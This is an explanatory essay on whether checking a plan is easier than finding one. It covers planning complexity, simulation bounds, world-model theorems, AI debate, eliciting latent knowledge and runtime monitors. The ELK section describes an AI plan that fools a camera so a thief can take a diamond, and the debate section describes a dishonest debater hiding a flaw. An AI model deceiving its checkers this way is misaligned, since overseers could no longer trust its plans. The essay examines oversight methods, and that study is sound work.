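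Pr(path) = t(s<sub>0</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>1</sub>) × t(s<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>, s<sub>2</sub>) × … × t(s<sub>k−1</sub>, a<sub>k</sub>, s<sub>k</sub>)

The value of the plan is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that end in the goal. The checker determines whether this value exceeds some threshold, such as one half.

If an uncertain event with two outcomes, such as a rise or fall in fuel prices, affects the council's charging scheme each month, there are 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 paths through the first year and about 10<sup>18</sup> through the first five. A checker can often avoid listing them, because two paths that reach the same state at the same time have the same chance of success from then on. It can start at the end of the plan and work backwards, calculating each state's chance of success from those of the states that might follow it. The work then depends on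 the number of states and steps instead of the number of paths.

This shortcut works when the description lists every state separately. Littman and colleagues show that checking a fixed sequence of actions is then quick, while finding a short one that is good enough is NP-complete. But most descriptions of interest are compact, listing facts and leaving the states implicit. Thirty yes-or-no facts allow about a billion states, and a hundred allow more than 10<sup>30</sup>.

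### A sand castle

Littman and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a world described by two facts, whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle. The goal is to have a castle. Digging produces a moat with probability 1/2. An attempt to build the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat to hold back the waves, and 1/4 if there isn't. If an attempt fails when there is a moat, the moat collapses with probability 1/2.

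With time for two actions, building twice is more likely to succeed than digging first. The moat improves the odds of an attempt, but digging it uses up a turn that could have been another attempt. Digging works half the time, and the castle then succeeds with probability 1/2. If the digging fails, the castle succeeds with probability 1/4, so the total for digging first is 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375. Building twice fails only if both attempts fail, which has probability (3/4)<sup>2</sup>, so it succeeds with probability 0.4375.

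Suppose a three-action plan is to dig, build and build again. If the digging works, the first attempt to build succeeds with probability 1/2. If that attempt fails, the moat has an even chance of surviving, so the second attempt succeeds with probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8. The probability that one of the two attempts succeeds is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/8 = 0.6875. If the digging fails, that probability is 0.4375, as before. The plan's overall probability of success is the average of the two cases, 0.5625. Building three times does slightly better, at 1 − (3/4)<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.578.

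The same calculation for n actions shows that digging once and then building fails with probability (3/4)<sup>n</sup> + (1/4)<sup>n</sup>, whereas building every time fails with probability (3/4)<sup>n</sup>. The moat plan is therefore always more likely to fail, though the difference is less than 0.001 with five or more actions. Moats do protect castles, but a checker who approved the plan for that reason would be wrong.

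Observing the result of each action helps. Littman and colleagues give a plan that digs up to three times, stops digging as soon as there is a moat, and then builds once. It succeeds with probability 0.46875, compared with 0.4375 for a fixed plan of two digs and one build, and takes fewer actions on average. It is still less likely to succeed than building three times.

This world is small enough to work out by hand, and checking a plan in it takes less work than making one. Evaluating one three-action plan takes a few multiplications, while a planner looking for the best fixed plan may have to compare eight action sequences. For plans of n actions, there are 2<sup>n</sup> sequences.

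### Checking becomes hard, and finding harder

When a planning problem is described compactly, evaluating a plan with even one action can be hard. Littman and colleagues prove this by turning any logical formula into a world with a single action. The action sets each variable to true or false by a coin toss, and succeeds if the resulting assignment makes the formula true. Taking the action once therefore succeeds with probability above one half exactly when more than half of all assignments make the formula true. Deciding whether they do is the standard PP-complete problem, so a checker that could quickly evaluate every such plan could quickly solve every problem in PP.

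A single successful assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, but it gives almost no information about whether a majority of assignments succeed. PP is at least as hard as NP, because a method that can compare the number of successful assignments with any threshold can also determine whether at least one exists.

Finding a plan requires choosing as well as counting. In the corresponding problem about formulas, the planner sets the first k variables, coin tosses set the rest, and the question is whether the planner can make the formula true more than half the time. This is ordinary satisfiability if the planner sets every variable, and the PP problem above if the planner sets none. The general version is complete for NP<sup>PP</sup>, the class of problems that a computer could solve by guessing an answer and checking it with a method for solving PP problems.

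Littman and colleagues find that if evaluating a plan is complete for some class C, deciding whether a good plan exists is typically complete for NP<sup>C</sup>, which corresponds to guessing a plan and then doing a check of type C. The table gives four of their results, including two where the usual gap between evaluating a plan and finding one disappears or reverses.

| Type of plan and world | Checking a given plan | Deciding whether a good one exists |
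|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence, known effects, compact description | P-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed sequence, uncertain effects, compact description | PP-complete | NP<sup>PP</sup>-complete |
| Plan with loops, compact description | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Order of steps left open, every state listed, average over all orders | PP-complete | NP-complete |

For fixed sequences, checking is easier than planning, as far as anyone knows, but no longer easy. Nobody has proved that PP and NP<sup>PP</sup> differ, just as nobody has proved that P and NP do. The results also concern the hardest cases. Littman and colleagues mention early experiments in which random PP problems behaved much like random NP problems, and this gave them some hope that the shortcuts developed for NP would work for PP too.

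A plan with loops can repeat an action until something happens. As before, the proof that such plans are hard to check uses a world with only one action, but this world involves no chance. Each use of the action carries out one step of a long computation, and the plan repeats it until the computation accepts its input. No other plan could do better, so deciding whether a good plan exists is the same as checking this one, and all the difficulty comes from working out the plan's consequences.

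In the last row of the table, checking appears harder than finding because the planner can avoid the plans that are hard to check. A plan that leaves the order of its steps open stands for many sequences, and evaluating it means averaging over all of them. If such a plan has a high enough average, at least one of its sequences is good enough, and the planner can submit that sequence instead, which is quick to check when every state is listed. Christiano made a similar point about the program that may never halt, that someone who can ask for a different submission doesn't have to judge the hard one. A council, for instance, could tell its consultant to fix the order in which the new bus lanes, parking fees and tolls come into force.

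### Plans that must work in every case

Some goals require a plan that is guaranteed to work, not just likely to. In conformant planning, the planner doesn't fully know the starting state and has to find one sequence of actions that works in every possible case. *Answer Set Planning* (2022) uses a standard example in which someone must disarm a bomb by dunking it in a toilet, but doesn't know whether the toilet is clogged. Flushing the toilet and then dunking the bomb works either way.

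One unknown fact gives two possible starting states, and thirty give about a billion. A program like VAL can quickly check whether the plan works from any one of them. A single starting state where the plan fails is enough to reject it, but accepting the plan requires ruling out every such state. When actions have known effects, checking a plan is coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have proofs that can be checked quickly.

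Finding a conformant plan of limited length is then one level harder, complete for the class Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>, according to *Answer Set Planning*. This class consists of problems that a computer could solve by guessing an answer and then doing a coNP check, so the pattern that Littman and colleagues describe holds here too. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) attributes the extra difficulty over classical planning to the fact that checking stays hard even for short plans. Without a limit on length, deciding whether a plan exists is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponentially large memory. *Phase Transitions of Plan Modification in Conformant Planning* (2010) credits the proof to Jussi Rintanen.

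These results bear on Leike's hope that assistants can help people by pointing out flaws. If a plan must work from every starting state, one confirmed failure is enough to reject it. But if it only has to work more than half the time, describing one way it could fail shows very little, because a plan that works 60% of the time can also fail in many ways. To refute a claim about probability, the critic has to show that the total probability of failure is too high.

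Programs can sometimes avoid checking the starting states one at a time. The method in *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2011) represents sets of states as logical formulas and computes an action's effect on all the states in a set at once. This can save a great deal of work when the sets have a simple structure, but the worst cases remain hard.

### Games against nature

A city can set a charge, see how many drivers stay away, and then change the charge, rather than fix its whole scheme in advance. The computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou called problems of this kind games against nature, because the player takes turns with chance instead of an opponent. Deciding whether the player has a strategy that wins more than half the time is PSPACE-complete. Littman and colleagues got the same result for conditional plans of limited duration in compact descriptions.

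A full strategy must include a decision for every possible history. If each round has two possible outcomes, a strategy for twenty rounds contains 1,048,575 decisions, which may be too many for a checker to read. Littman and colleagues point out that some problems have no good plan short enough to write down, and they consider it more useful to ask whether a good plan of limited size exists.

Restricting the size of a strategy also makes it easier to check. Suppose the council's strategy is a short rule, such as "raise the charge by fifty cents after any month with more than 80,000 cars a day". Littman and colleagues show that evaluating such a rule over a limited number of steps is PP-complete, the same as for a fixed sequence. The best short rule may do worse than the best strategy overall, so a council that insists on a short rule may give up some performance to get a strategy it can examine.

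### Estimating the answer by simulation

The PP-completeness result applies to exact answers in the worst case, but most checkers can accept an approximate answer. They can run the plan many times in the model, drawing each uncertain event at random, and count the successes instead of adding up every path. Each run takes little computation even if the description is compact, because the computer only has to draw the new value of each fact in turn.

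Suppose the plan's true probability of success is p, and a fraction p̂ of N independent runs succeed. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the estimate is off by ε or more:

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e<sup>−2Nε²</sup>

To derive the bound, let X be 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failure. For any positive number λ, the average of e<sup>λ(X − p)</sup> is at most e<sup>λ²/8</sup>, because X stays within an interval of length 1. The runs are independent, so the product of these exponentials over all N runs has an average of at most e<sup>Nλ²/8</sup>. If the estimate is too high by at least ε, the product is at least e<sup>λNε</sup>. The probability that a positive quantity reaches a given level is at most its average divided by that level, so the probability of such an estimate is at most e<sup>N(λ²/8 − λε)</sup>. Choosing λ = 4ε minimizes this bound, giving e<sup>−2Nε²</sup>. The factor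 of 2 covers estimates that are too low.

For an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, which gives N ≥ ln(40) / (2 × 0.01<sup>2</sup>), or about 18,500 runs. The formula doesn't include the number of states, so evaluating a plan with fifty actions takes fewer than a million simulated actions, whether its world has four states or 10<sup>30</sup>.

This doesn't contradict the PP result, because a hard case can be a near tie. With a hundred coin tosses, a plan that works in exactly half the cases and a plan that works in one more case differ in their probability of success by about 10<sup>−30</sup>, and telling them apart by simulation would take roughly 10<sup>60</sup> runs. A council has no reason to care about such a small difference. If it only wants to distinguish plans that work at least 60% of the time from plans that work at most 50% of the time,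 it can estimate the probability of success with an error below 0.05, which takes about 740 runs.

Finding a plan stays NP-hard even with this tolerance, because classical planning with short plans is a special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. So if a trusted model exists and an approximate answer is acceptable, checking is feasible and easier than planning. This is the theory's strongest support for Christiano's view. Littman and colleagues noted in 1998 that no one knew whether simulation made planning easier in the worst case, and they cited strong negative results on finding near-optimal plans.

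The checker needs to make new runs instead of accepting the planner's score. Suppose a planner tests a million plans with 18,500 runs each, and every plan has a true success rate of 50%. The highest score will be close to 52% by luck alone, so even an honest planner will report an inflated score. A new set of 18,500 runs on that plan will usually give a result much closer to 50%. This check takes a millionth as many runs as the planner's search, which used 18.5 billion.

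Simulation can also evaluate a strategy that is too long to read. In each run, the checker asks the planner only for its reply to the events that have just occurred. At twenty rounds each, 18,500 runs require 370,000 replies, which is practical if the planner is a computer program but not if it is a committee.

### Rare outcomes and wrong models

An error of 0.01 is small for a plan that works half the time, but very large for a disaster that should happen less than once in a million attempts. If the true risk is one in a million, 18,500 runs will contain no disaster about 98% of the time. That result would let analysts conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the risk is below about one in 6,000. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about three million runs without a disaster, which may be feasible on a computer but often isn't in physical tests. Analysts can steer a simulation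 towards the dangerous cases and correct the estimate accordingly, but they first have to know roughly where those cases are. Guaranteeing that a plan never fails is harder still, because random runs will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs from only one starting state in a billion.

More runs don't correct an error in the model. In the sand-castle world, suppose that an attempt without a moat really succeeds with probability 1/8, but the model uses 1/4. Digging and then building then works with probability 1/4 + 1/16 = 0.3125, and building twice with probability 1 − (7/8)<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.234. Digging the moat is the better plan, but simulations of the model will keep giving an estimate close to 0.4375 for building twice, with a margin of error that shrinks as the runs accumulate, because the margin measures only sampling error.

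The ranking changes when the chance of success without a moat falls below about 0.19. A modeller who overestimates this chance by 0.06 can therefore recommend the wrong plan. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating it to within 0.06 takes a little over 500 real attempts without a moat, each using sand, time and a tide. The corresponding figure in the charging scheme is the share of drivers who will give up the trip, and the council can't observe 500 independent cities to estimate it.

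A checker could treat the doubtful figure as uncertain too, for example by giving 1/4 and 1/8 equal odds and simulating both. This is better than ignoring the doubt, but the equal odds become part of the model, and the checker needs some reason to believe them.

VAL also needs the goal as an input. Howey and colleagues, who developed VAL further for a space-operations project in which people and software plan together, mention goals that no planning language can express, including political, ambiguous, secret and changeable ones. With such goals, VAL can confirm only that the plan is executable and meets the part of the goal that someone has written down.

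Every result above assumes a complete and correct description of the states, the actions, their probabilities and the goal. The comparison between planner and checker leaves out the work of producing that description, which may be most of the work for the charging scheme. A consultant who has spent a year finding out how drivers respond can simulate a hundred schemes in an afternoon. The council can do the same if it has the consultant's model and good reason to trust it.

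## Theory: how much of the planner's knowledge a checker needs

A council that lacks the consultant's model may still have a model of its own. But Yudkowsky argues that an AI's best plans will depend on facts that people don't know, which suggests that a checker needs a world model as good as the planner's. If a plan works because of a fact the checker doesn't know, the checker can't tell it from a plan that fails.

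Suppose the council can charge drivers on only one of two bridges, and the charge will work only if the buses alongside have empty seats. The consultant knows that the north buses are full and the south buses half empty, so he proposes the south bridge. The council knows nothing about the buses, and the two bridges carry the same traffic, so the two plans look equally good to it. If it accepts either plan with probability q, it rejects the failing one with probability 1 − q. Its chances of accepting the working plan and rejecting the failing one therefore average 1/2 whatever q is, the same as tossing a coin.

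The example supports a narrower conclusion than the argument's, though. The council needs only one of the facts the consultant knows, the one about the buses. Two sets of theorems seem to support the broader claim that a checker's model must match the planner's.

### The good regulator theorem

The older theorem is from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). A regulator is anything that responds to disturbances to control an outcome, such as an airport's control tower. Let S be what happens in the rest of the system, R the regulator's response, and Z the outcome, which depends on both. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z). Entropy measures unpredictability and is zero when the outcome is always the same.

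Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator gives one fixed response to each state of the system, so that R = h(S) for some function h. An optimal regulator minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. If a regulator facing the same state sometimes produced outcome z<sub>1</sub> and sometimes z<sub>2</sub>, it could lower that entropy by shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall, so it wouldn't be optimal. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Choosing randomly among those responses doesn't change the outcome, so the simplest optimal regulator uses only one of them.

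Conant and Ashby call the function h a model of the system, but h need not contain any knowledge of the system. If a council closed the city centre to cars, the outcome would be zero cars every day, so the entropy of the outcome would be zero. This policy gives the same response to every state, so it requires no knowledge of drivers. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make the same objection about constant policies in *General agents contain world models*. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators aren't models, though they consider those regulators unnecessarily complex.

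Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so the regulator never has to work anything out. He offers a version that does require a model. The regulator receives some information, stores part of it, and only later learns which decision it has to make. If it must store as little as possible and the possible decisions are varied enough, the smallest memory that still allows the best choice contains exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states. The regulator needs this model because it doesn't know which decision it will face, whereas a checker already knows which plan it has to check.

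*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend on how the observer describes the system. None of these results concerns a checker.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, prove a stronger result about planners. Their agent accepts any goal from a large family, which includes sequences such as "reach state A, then state B" and choices between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. The researchers assume that the world has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and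 that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other.

Under these conditions, anyone who can query the agent's choices can estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 1/4 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.065 for goals of depth 101 and 0.020 for goals of depth 1,001.

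The method amounts to offering the agent bets. In the sand-castle world, an attempt without a moat succeeds with probability 1/4. Suppose the waves clear the beach after every attempt, and the agent must choose between the goal of building at most k castles in the next hundred attempts and the goal of building more than k. An optimal agent chooses "more than k" when k is 24 or less, and "at most k" when k is 25 or more. We can infer from where it switches that the success rate is about 25 in 100.

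Richens and colleagues tested this on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models still had a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or can't see the whole state, and shows that competence at a smaller family of goals is enough. In 2024, Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a model of what causes what.

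Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal planner's choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities when its goals are only one step away. An agent with deeper goals may also know little about rare events. With δ still at 0.1 and goals of depth 1,001, the formula allows an error of about 0.0015 for a probability of 0.001, which is more than the probability itself.

The theorem does not directly apply to someone who judges a single plan, because one verdict shows only whether one probability is above or below a threshold. But the proof uses only the agent's choices between pairs of goals. It should therefore extend to a checker who could reliably pick the more achievable goal from every such pair, since those choices would reveal the same probabilities. So a person who can judge every possible plan for a city needs a good model of the city, but judging one road charge takes only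 the part of the model that bears on it.

### What one plan depends on

A checker can need only a small part of the planner's knowledge. In the sand-castle world, let q be the chance that an attempt without a moat succeeds. Building three times produces a castle with probability 1 − (1 − q)<sup>3</sup>, which is above one half whenever q is above about 0.206. To confirm that the plan is more likely than not to work, the checker only has to know that q is at least 0.21. It doesn't need to know how often digging works or how well a moat protects a castle. A planner looking for the best plan needs those numbers, and so does a checker that must confirm that no better plan exists.

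Virgo and colleagues' definition of regulation also reduces what a checker needs to know. They call a regulator good if the system, once inside some set of acceptable states, never leaves it. Given such a set, a checker only has to confirm that each state in the set leads to a state that is also in the set, and can ignore the rest of the world.

A checker can also ask the planner which facts a plan depends on, then test them one at a time. The household robot in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for its own plans. A language model lists guesses that the plan relies on, such as "there may be a plate in the fridge", and states what the robot must do to test each one. To test that guess, the robot must stand at the open fridge. The planner adds these tests to the plan, and the robot plans again if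 a guess turns out to be wrong.

Some of the robot's guesses are about the effects of actions, for instance that pressing a certain button turns on the kitchen light. It can test this guess by pressing the button, because pressing the wrong one does little harm. The council's guess that drivers will give up their trips is also about the effect of an action, but the council would have to charge drivers to test it.

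In *As Expected*, Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026) had language models state the expected result of each action in a batch, and stopped the batch when an actual result differed. On simulated household tasks, this raised the average score from 83.6 to 88.6 out of 100, almost equal to the 88.8 of a system that replanned after every action. But they warn that a bad strategy can still produce every expected result, and that an irreversible mistake may occur before the comparison reveals it.

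Testing facts separately also leaves some doubt about each one, and these doubts add up. If a plan depends on ten facts, and each has an independent 5% chance of being false even after testing, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. Even an honest planner may leave a fact off the list without realising that the plan depends on it.

### Questioning a stronger planner

Some claims, such as the claim that a plan succeeds in most of a billion possible futures, are too large to break into facts that a person could test separately. Complexity theorists have shown that a weak checker can settle many such claims by questioning a much more powerful prover that it doesn't have to trust. IP (interactive proof) is the class of problems for which this works with a checker that runs quickly, chooses some questions at random, and has only a tiny chance of accepting a false claim. Adi Shamir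 proved in 1990 that IP = PSPACE. PSPACE contains PP, so a checker can use an interactive proof to verify even the exact probability that a plan succeeds in a compactly described world.

For example, suppose the charging plan fails only if the buses fill up (x = 1) and employers also refund the charge (y = 1), and each event has a 50% chance of happening. The formula 1 − xy equals 1 when the plan succeeds and 0 when it fails. Its total over the four cases is 3, but the prover claims it is 4.

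The checker first asks for the total over y = 0 and y = 1, written as a formula in x. The correct answer is 2 − x, which gives 2 when x = 0 and 1 when x = 1, for a total of 3. To defend a total of 4, the prover has to give a different formula, such as the constant 2. The checker now picks a random number for x, say 7, even though x stood for a yes-or-no event. The prover's formula gives 2, so the prover must defend the claim that 1 − 7y adds up to 2 over y = 0 and y = 1. The true total is −5. The prover again needs a false formula, this time in y, and offers the constant 1. The checker picks y = 3, calculates 1 − 7 × 3 = −20, and rejects the claim because the prover's formula gives 1.

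Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the prover avoids detection in a round only if the checker happens to pick the crossing point. If the checker chooses among a million numbers, the chance of this is at most one in a million per round. Checking a plan with thirty uncertain events takes thirty rounds, rather than an examination of a billion cases. More complicated plans produce curves that can cross more often, but the checker can compensate by choosing from a larger range of numbers.

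Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposite answers before a human judge, and each challenges the part of the other's case that it considers wrong, so the judge follows a single line of argument instead of the whole case. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that with perfect play, a judge limited to quick computations could settle any question in PSPACE.

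Perfect play in a debate may require an impractical amount of computation. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this in 2023 with doubly efficient debate. Under this method, if someone could answer the question directly with a reasonable amount of computation, the honest debater also needs only a reasonable amount, even against a far more powerful opponent. The judge needs much less than the debater.

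A dishonest or confused debater can still divide a false claim into a thousand plausible steps and leave a flaw that neither side can find. A judge who checked one step at random would find a single bad step only one time in a thousand. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and Irving published in 2025, one system, the prover, breaks the claim into parts, and another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. The prover must pick an estimate to dispute, and the debate continues on that part. The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw if the prover can't show that its estimates are wrong. An honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimates.

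### When the disputed step is a fact

Each of these methods ends with a step that the judge can settle. In the example with the buses and the refunds, the council could settle it by calculating 1 − xy at a single point, because everyone accepted that formula. If refunds alone are enough to defeat the plan, the right formula is 1 − y, and the plan succeeds in two cases out of four. An honest prover could still give the council a correct proof that 1 − xy adds up to 3 over the four cases, but that total would no longer be the number of cases in which the plan succeeds.

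Random questions work in an interactive proof because a false total forces the prover to give false values almost everywhere. One false belief about a city doesn't usually lead to many others. A consultant who wrongly thinks the south buses are half empty may be right about the north buses, the price of fuel and the number of parking spaces, so questions about those will not expose the mistake.

Debate does help with facts that someone can observe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the debaters refer to an outside source of answers, such as human judgement, which the judge needs to consult only a few times. For a plan, some of these answers could come from measurements. Two systems might argue about a charging scheme with hundreds of assumptions and narrow their disagreement to the number of empty seats on the south buses. An official could count those in a morning instead of checking every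 assumption.

But the systems might disagree about how many drivers will give up the trip. No one can count those drivers in advance, and perhaps neither system can predict the number accurately. The council then learns from the debate which forecast matters most, but it still has to run a trial or rely on someone's forecast.

### Using the planner's own model

A planner may know something that it can't put into words the checker understands. The Alignment Research Center set out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in a 2021 report. The aim is to train a second system, called a reporter, to answer people's questions from the planner's internal model, so that the checker can use that model instead of building its own.

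The report's main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People judge its plans by the predicted view from a camera. One plan keeps the diamond safe, while another lets a thief take it and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The predicted view is the same in both cases, but the AI's model may represent them differently.

People can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they know. On those questions, a reporter that uses the AI's model gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person would conclude from the camera. The two differ only when the person would be wrong, which is when a checker most needs the reporter. The center's researchers described how each training method they considered could fail.

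Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could help, because it guarantees that a sufficiently capable agent's choices contain an accurate model of its world. Their method works without access to the agent's internal workings, but it needs a list of the world's states, and a world with only 20 states and 5 actions already has 2,000 transition probabilities to estimate.

The guarantee also assumes that the agent succeeds at a wide range of goals in the real world, which is close to what a checker wants to find out. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent merely acts consistently with its own model, the method recovers that model, whether or not it is correct. A council could still use the recovered model to learn that the consultant's plan assumes one driver in four will give up the trip, and compare that share with those in other cities. But if the council only ran the plan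 through the model, it would repeat the consultant's mistakes about drivers and catch only his mistakes in reasoning.

### Tests with robots and language models

*Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026) varied the checker's model but kept the planner the same. The planner was a general AI model that took a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the red block to the left of the blue block", and proposed three plans for a robot arm. A separate world model predicted the scene after each step, and a critic scored whether the final scene met the goal.

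In one test, the checker ranked all the valid plans for 42 real scenes. Working directly from the camera images, Eze and Crick's world model ranked a correct plan first in 71% of scenes, compared with 24% for a weaker world model and about 6% for chance. When they first fitted a simulated scene to each image, the two models' scores rose to 97.6% and 71.4%, respectively. The simulated scenes gave a better description of where the blocks started, so much of the weaker model's difficulty had been in locating them.

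With the weaker model on the real robot, the checker had still not approved 38% of the plans after the maximum two rounds of replanning, and the robot carried them out anyway. These plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for the approved plans. Approval therefore did not appear to predict success, but this was a poor test because there were only 60 attempts, 95% of the plans were correct, and most failures happened because the arm gripped or placed a block badly.

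The same problem affects the main result. The robot succeeded in 83% of attempts with the better checker and 53% with no checker, but the planner alone had proposed a correct plan 93% of the time. Bad plans can directly account for only about 7 of the 30 percentage points. In a simulated assembly task, plans that passed the weaker checker succeeded more often than plans that passed the better one, 76% against 62%. But the weaker checker rejected 70% of plans, compared with 49% for the better one, and the system finished fewer tasks overall when using it.

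Checking also took longer than proposing. Each planning call took 24 seconds with the better checker and 3.4 seconds without one. The planner could be quick because it didn't predict how the blocks would move, but the checker needed a model of that movement.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how the strength of the model that produces an answer affects how well other models can check it. They had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. One large model rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from a weak model, but only 17% of those from a strong one. To make the comparison fair, they used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once. In the examples they examined, weak models contradicted themselves, while strong models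 made an early mistake and reasoned consistently from it.

Models that were better at solving problems were usually better at checking solutions too, which fits the view that a checker needs much of the planner's ability. On hard mathematical problems, however, the average of the rates at which checkers accepted correct solutions and rejected wrong ones levelled off at about 65% as the checkers improved. Zhou and colleagues suggest that checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so on a hard problem they may reject a correct solution because their own is wrong. These checkers couldn't question the other model or look anything up, and the problems had known answers, so the figures may not apply to plans.

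If they did, approval by such a checker would mean little. Suppose 10% of plans are bad and the checker accepts 95% of the good ones. If it rejects 68% of the bad plans, just under 4% of the plans it accepts are bad. If it rejects only 17% of the bad plans, almost 9% of those it accepts are bad, barely lower than the 10% without any checking.

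## Theory: checking that a plan avoids harm and checking that it works

A checker who can't tell whether a plan will succeed may still be able to confirm that it won't do serious harm. Confirming that the charging scheme never bills an ambulance, for example, doesn't require knowing how many drivers will give up their trips. Computer scientists have studied a similar distinction since the 1970s, and it helps explain when ruling out harm is easier than confirming success.

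### Safety and liveness

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides the claims people want to prove about programs into two types. A safety property is a claim that something will not happen, such as that a program never stops with a wrong answer. A liveness property is a claim that something must happen, such as that the program eventually stops. "No ambulance ever pays the charge" is a safety property, and "every overcharged driver eventually gets a refund" is a liveness property.

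*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines safety and liveness properties precisely. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the program stops. An execution that violates a safety property does so at a definite point, and no continuation can undo the violation. Once an ambulance has paid, the scheme has broken its rule whatever the city does next. With a liveness property, every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the property. However long a driver has waited, the refund could still arrive tomorrow, so no record of past events can show a violation.

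Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. Suppose a ferry must run until a new bridge opens, and the bridge must open. The safety part is that the ferry never stops before the bridge opens, and the liveness part is that the bridge eventually opens. For any property P, the safety part is that the execution never reaches a point where P can no longer be satisfied. The liveness part is that the execution either satisfies P or reaches such a point. An execution that meets both must satisfy P.

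The distinction between safety and liveness doesn't match the everyday one between harm and success. The goal "80,000 cars or fewer within a year" is a safety property, because a count that is too high at the end of the year shows that the goal was missed. Computer Things' *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020) likewise classes every requirement with a time limit as a safety property. Conversely, if pollution drives the fish out of a river and they never return, the harm violates the liveness property that they eventually come back. Most practical goals have deadlines, so the formal distinction alone doesn't make harm easier to check than success.

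### Watching a plan as it runs

The distinction is more useful once a plan is under way. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* studied monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it if it is about to break a rule. To enforce a rule against sending messages after reading a file, for example, a monitor only has to record whether the program has read one. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, because they can observe what the program has done but not what it would do later.

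Monitors that work by halting a program can't even enforce every safety property. One example is the requirement that no user wait more than ten seconds for a printer. If the monitor halts the program, the user still keeps waiting. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, therefore distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. Similarly, a council can stop a payment that would take its traffic scheme over budget, but it can only observe how many drivers give up their trips. If traffic hasn't fallen enough by December, halting the scheme won't produce the missing reduction.

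Checkers can also reach a verdict on some liveness properties during execution. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, describes properties that a finite record can confirm. One example is "the bridge eventually opens", which people can confirm on the day it happens. But no finite record can confirm or refute the claim that traffic will always flow freely again after a jam.

Monitoring prevents harm only if it gives a warning while someone can still act. If a pesticide takes two weeks to reach a river, the first dead fish appear too late, because the harm could only be prevented before the spraying. To stop the spraying in time, a monitor has to predict its effects, just like someone who checks the plan in advance.

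### Covering every path in advance

A single bad path can refute a claim that a plan never does harm or a claim that it always succeeds, so both are easier to refute than to confirm. This imbalance disappears when the claims are about probabilities. "The plan does harm in at most half of all cases" means the same as "the plan is harmless in at least half of all cases", so limits on harm and guarantees of success both lead to PP problems. In technical terms, PP is closed under complement, which means that swapping the "yes" and "no" answers to a PP problem gives another PP problem.

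In practice, checking that a plan avoids harm and checking that it works differ in their probability thresholds. With the same model, ruling out a one-in-a-million harm by simulation takes thousands of times as many runs as confirming that a plan will probably succeed.

A proof can sometimes avoid this work. Lamport considered programs in which several processes run at once and their steps can occur in too many orders to test. In one example, a producer puts messages into a buffer with limited space, and a consumer takes them out. The producer checks for room before adding a message. The consumer may act between the check and the addition, but it can only make more room. Since the buffer starts empty and no single step can make it overflow, no sequence of steps can.

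An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every possible step. It acts as a witness for a safety claim. Finding the right invariant may take ingenuity, but a checker only has to examine each type of step once. Proofs of liveness need a different argument, usually based on a quantity that keeps falling and can't fall forever, such as the number of unpaid refunds. The checker must confirm that something reduces this number, not only that nothing increases it.

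### Checks that avoid a full forecast

A conservative check accepts only plans that it can show to be safe. It may reject some safe plans, but if its assumptions hold, it never accepts a harmful one. One method calculates a set of states that includes every state the plan could reach, and possibly some it couldn't. If no state in this set is harmful, the plan is safe.

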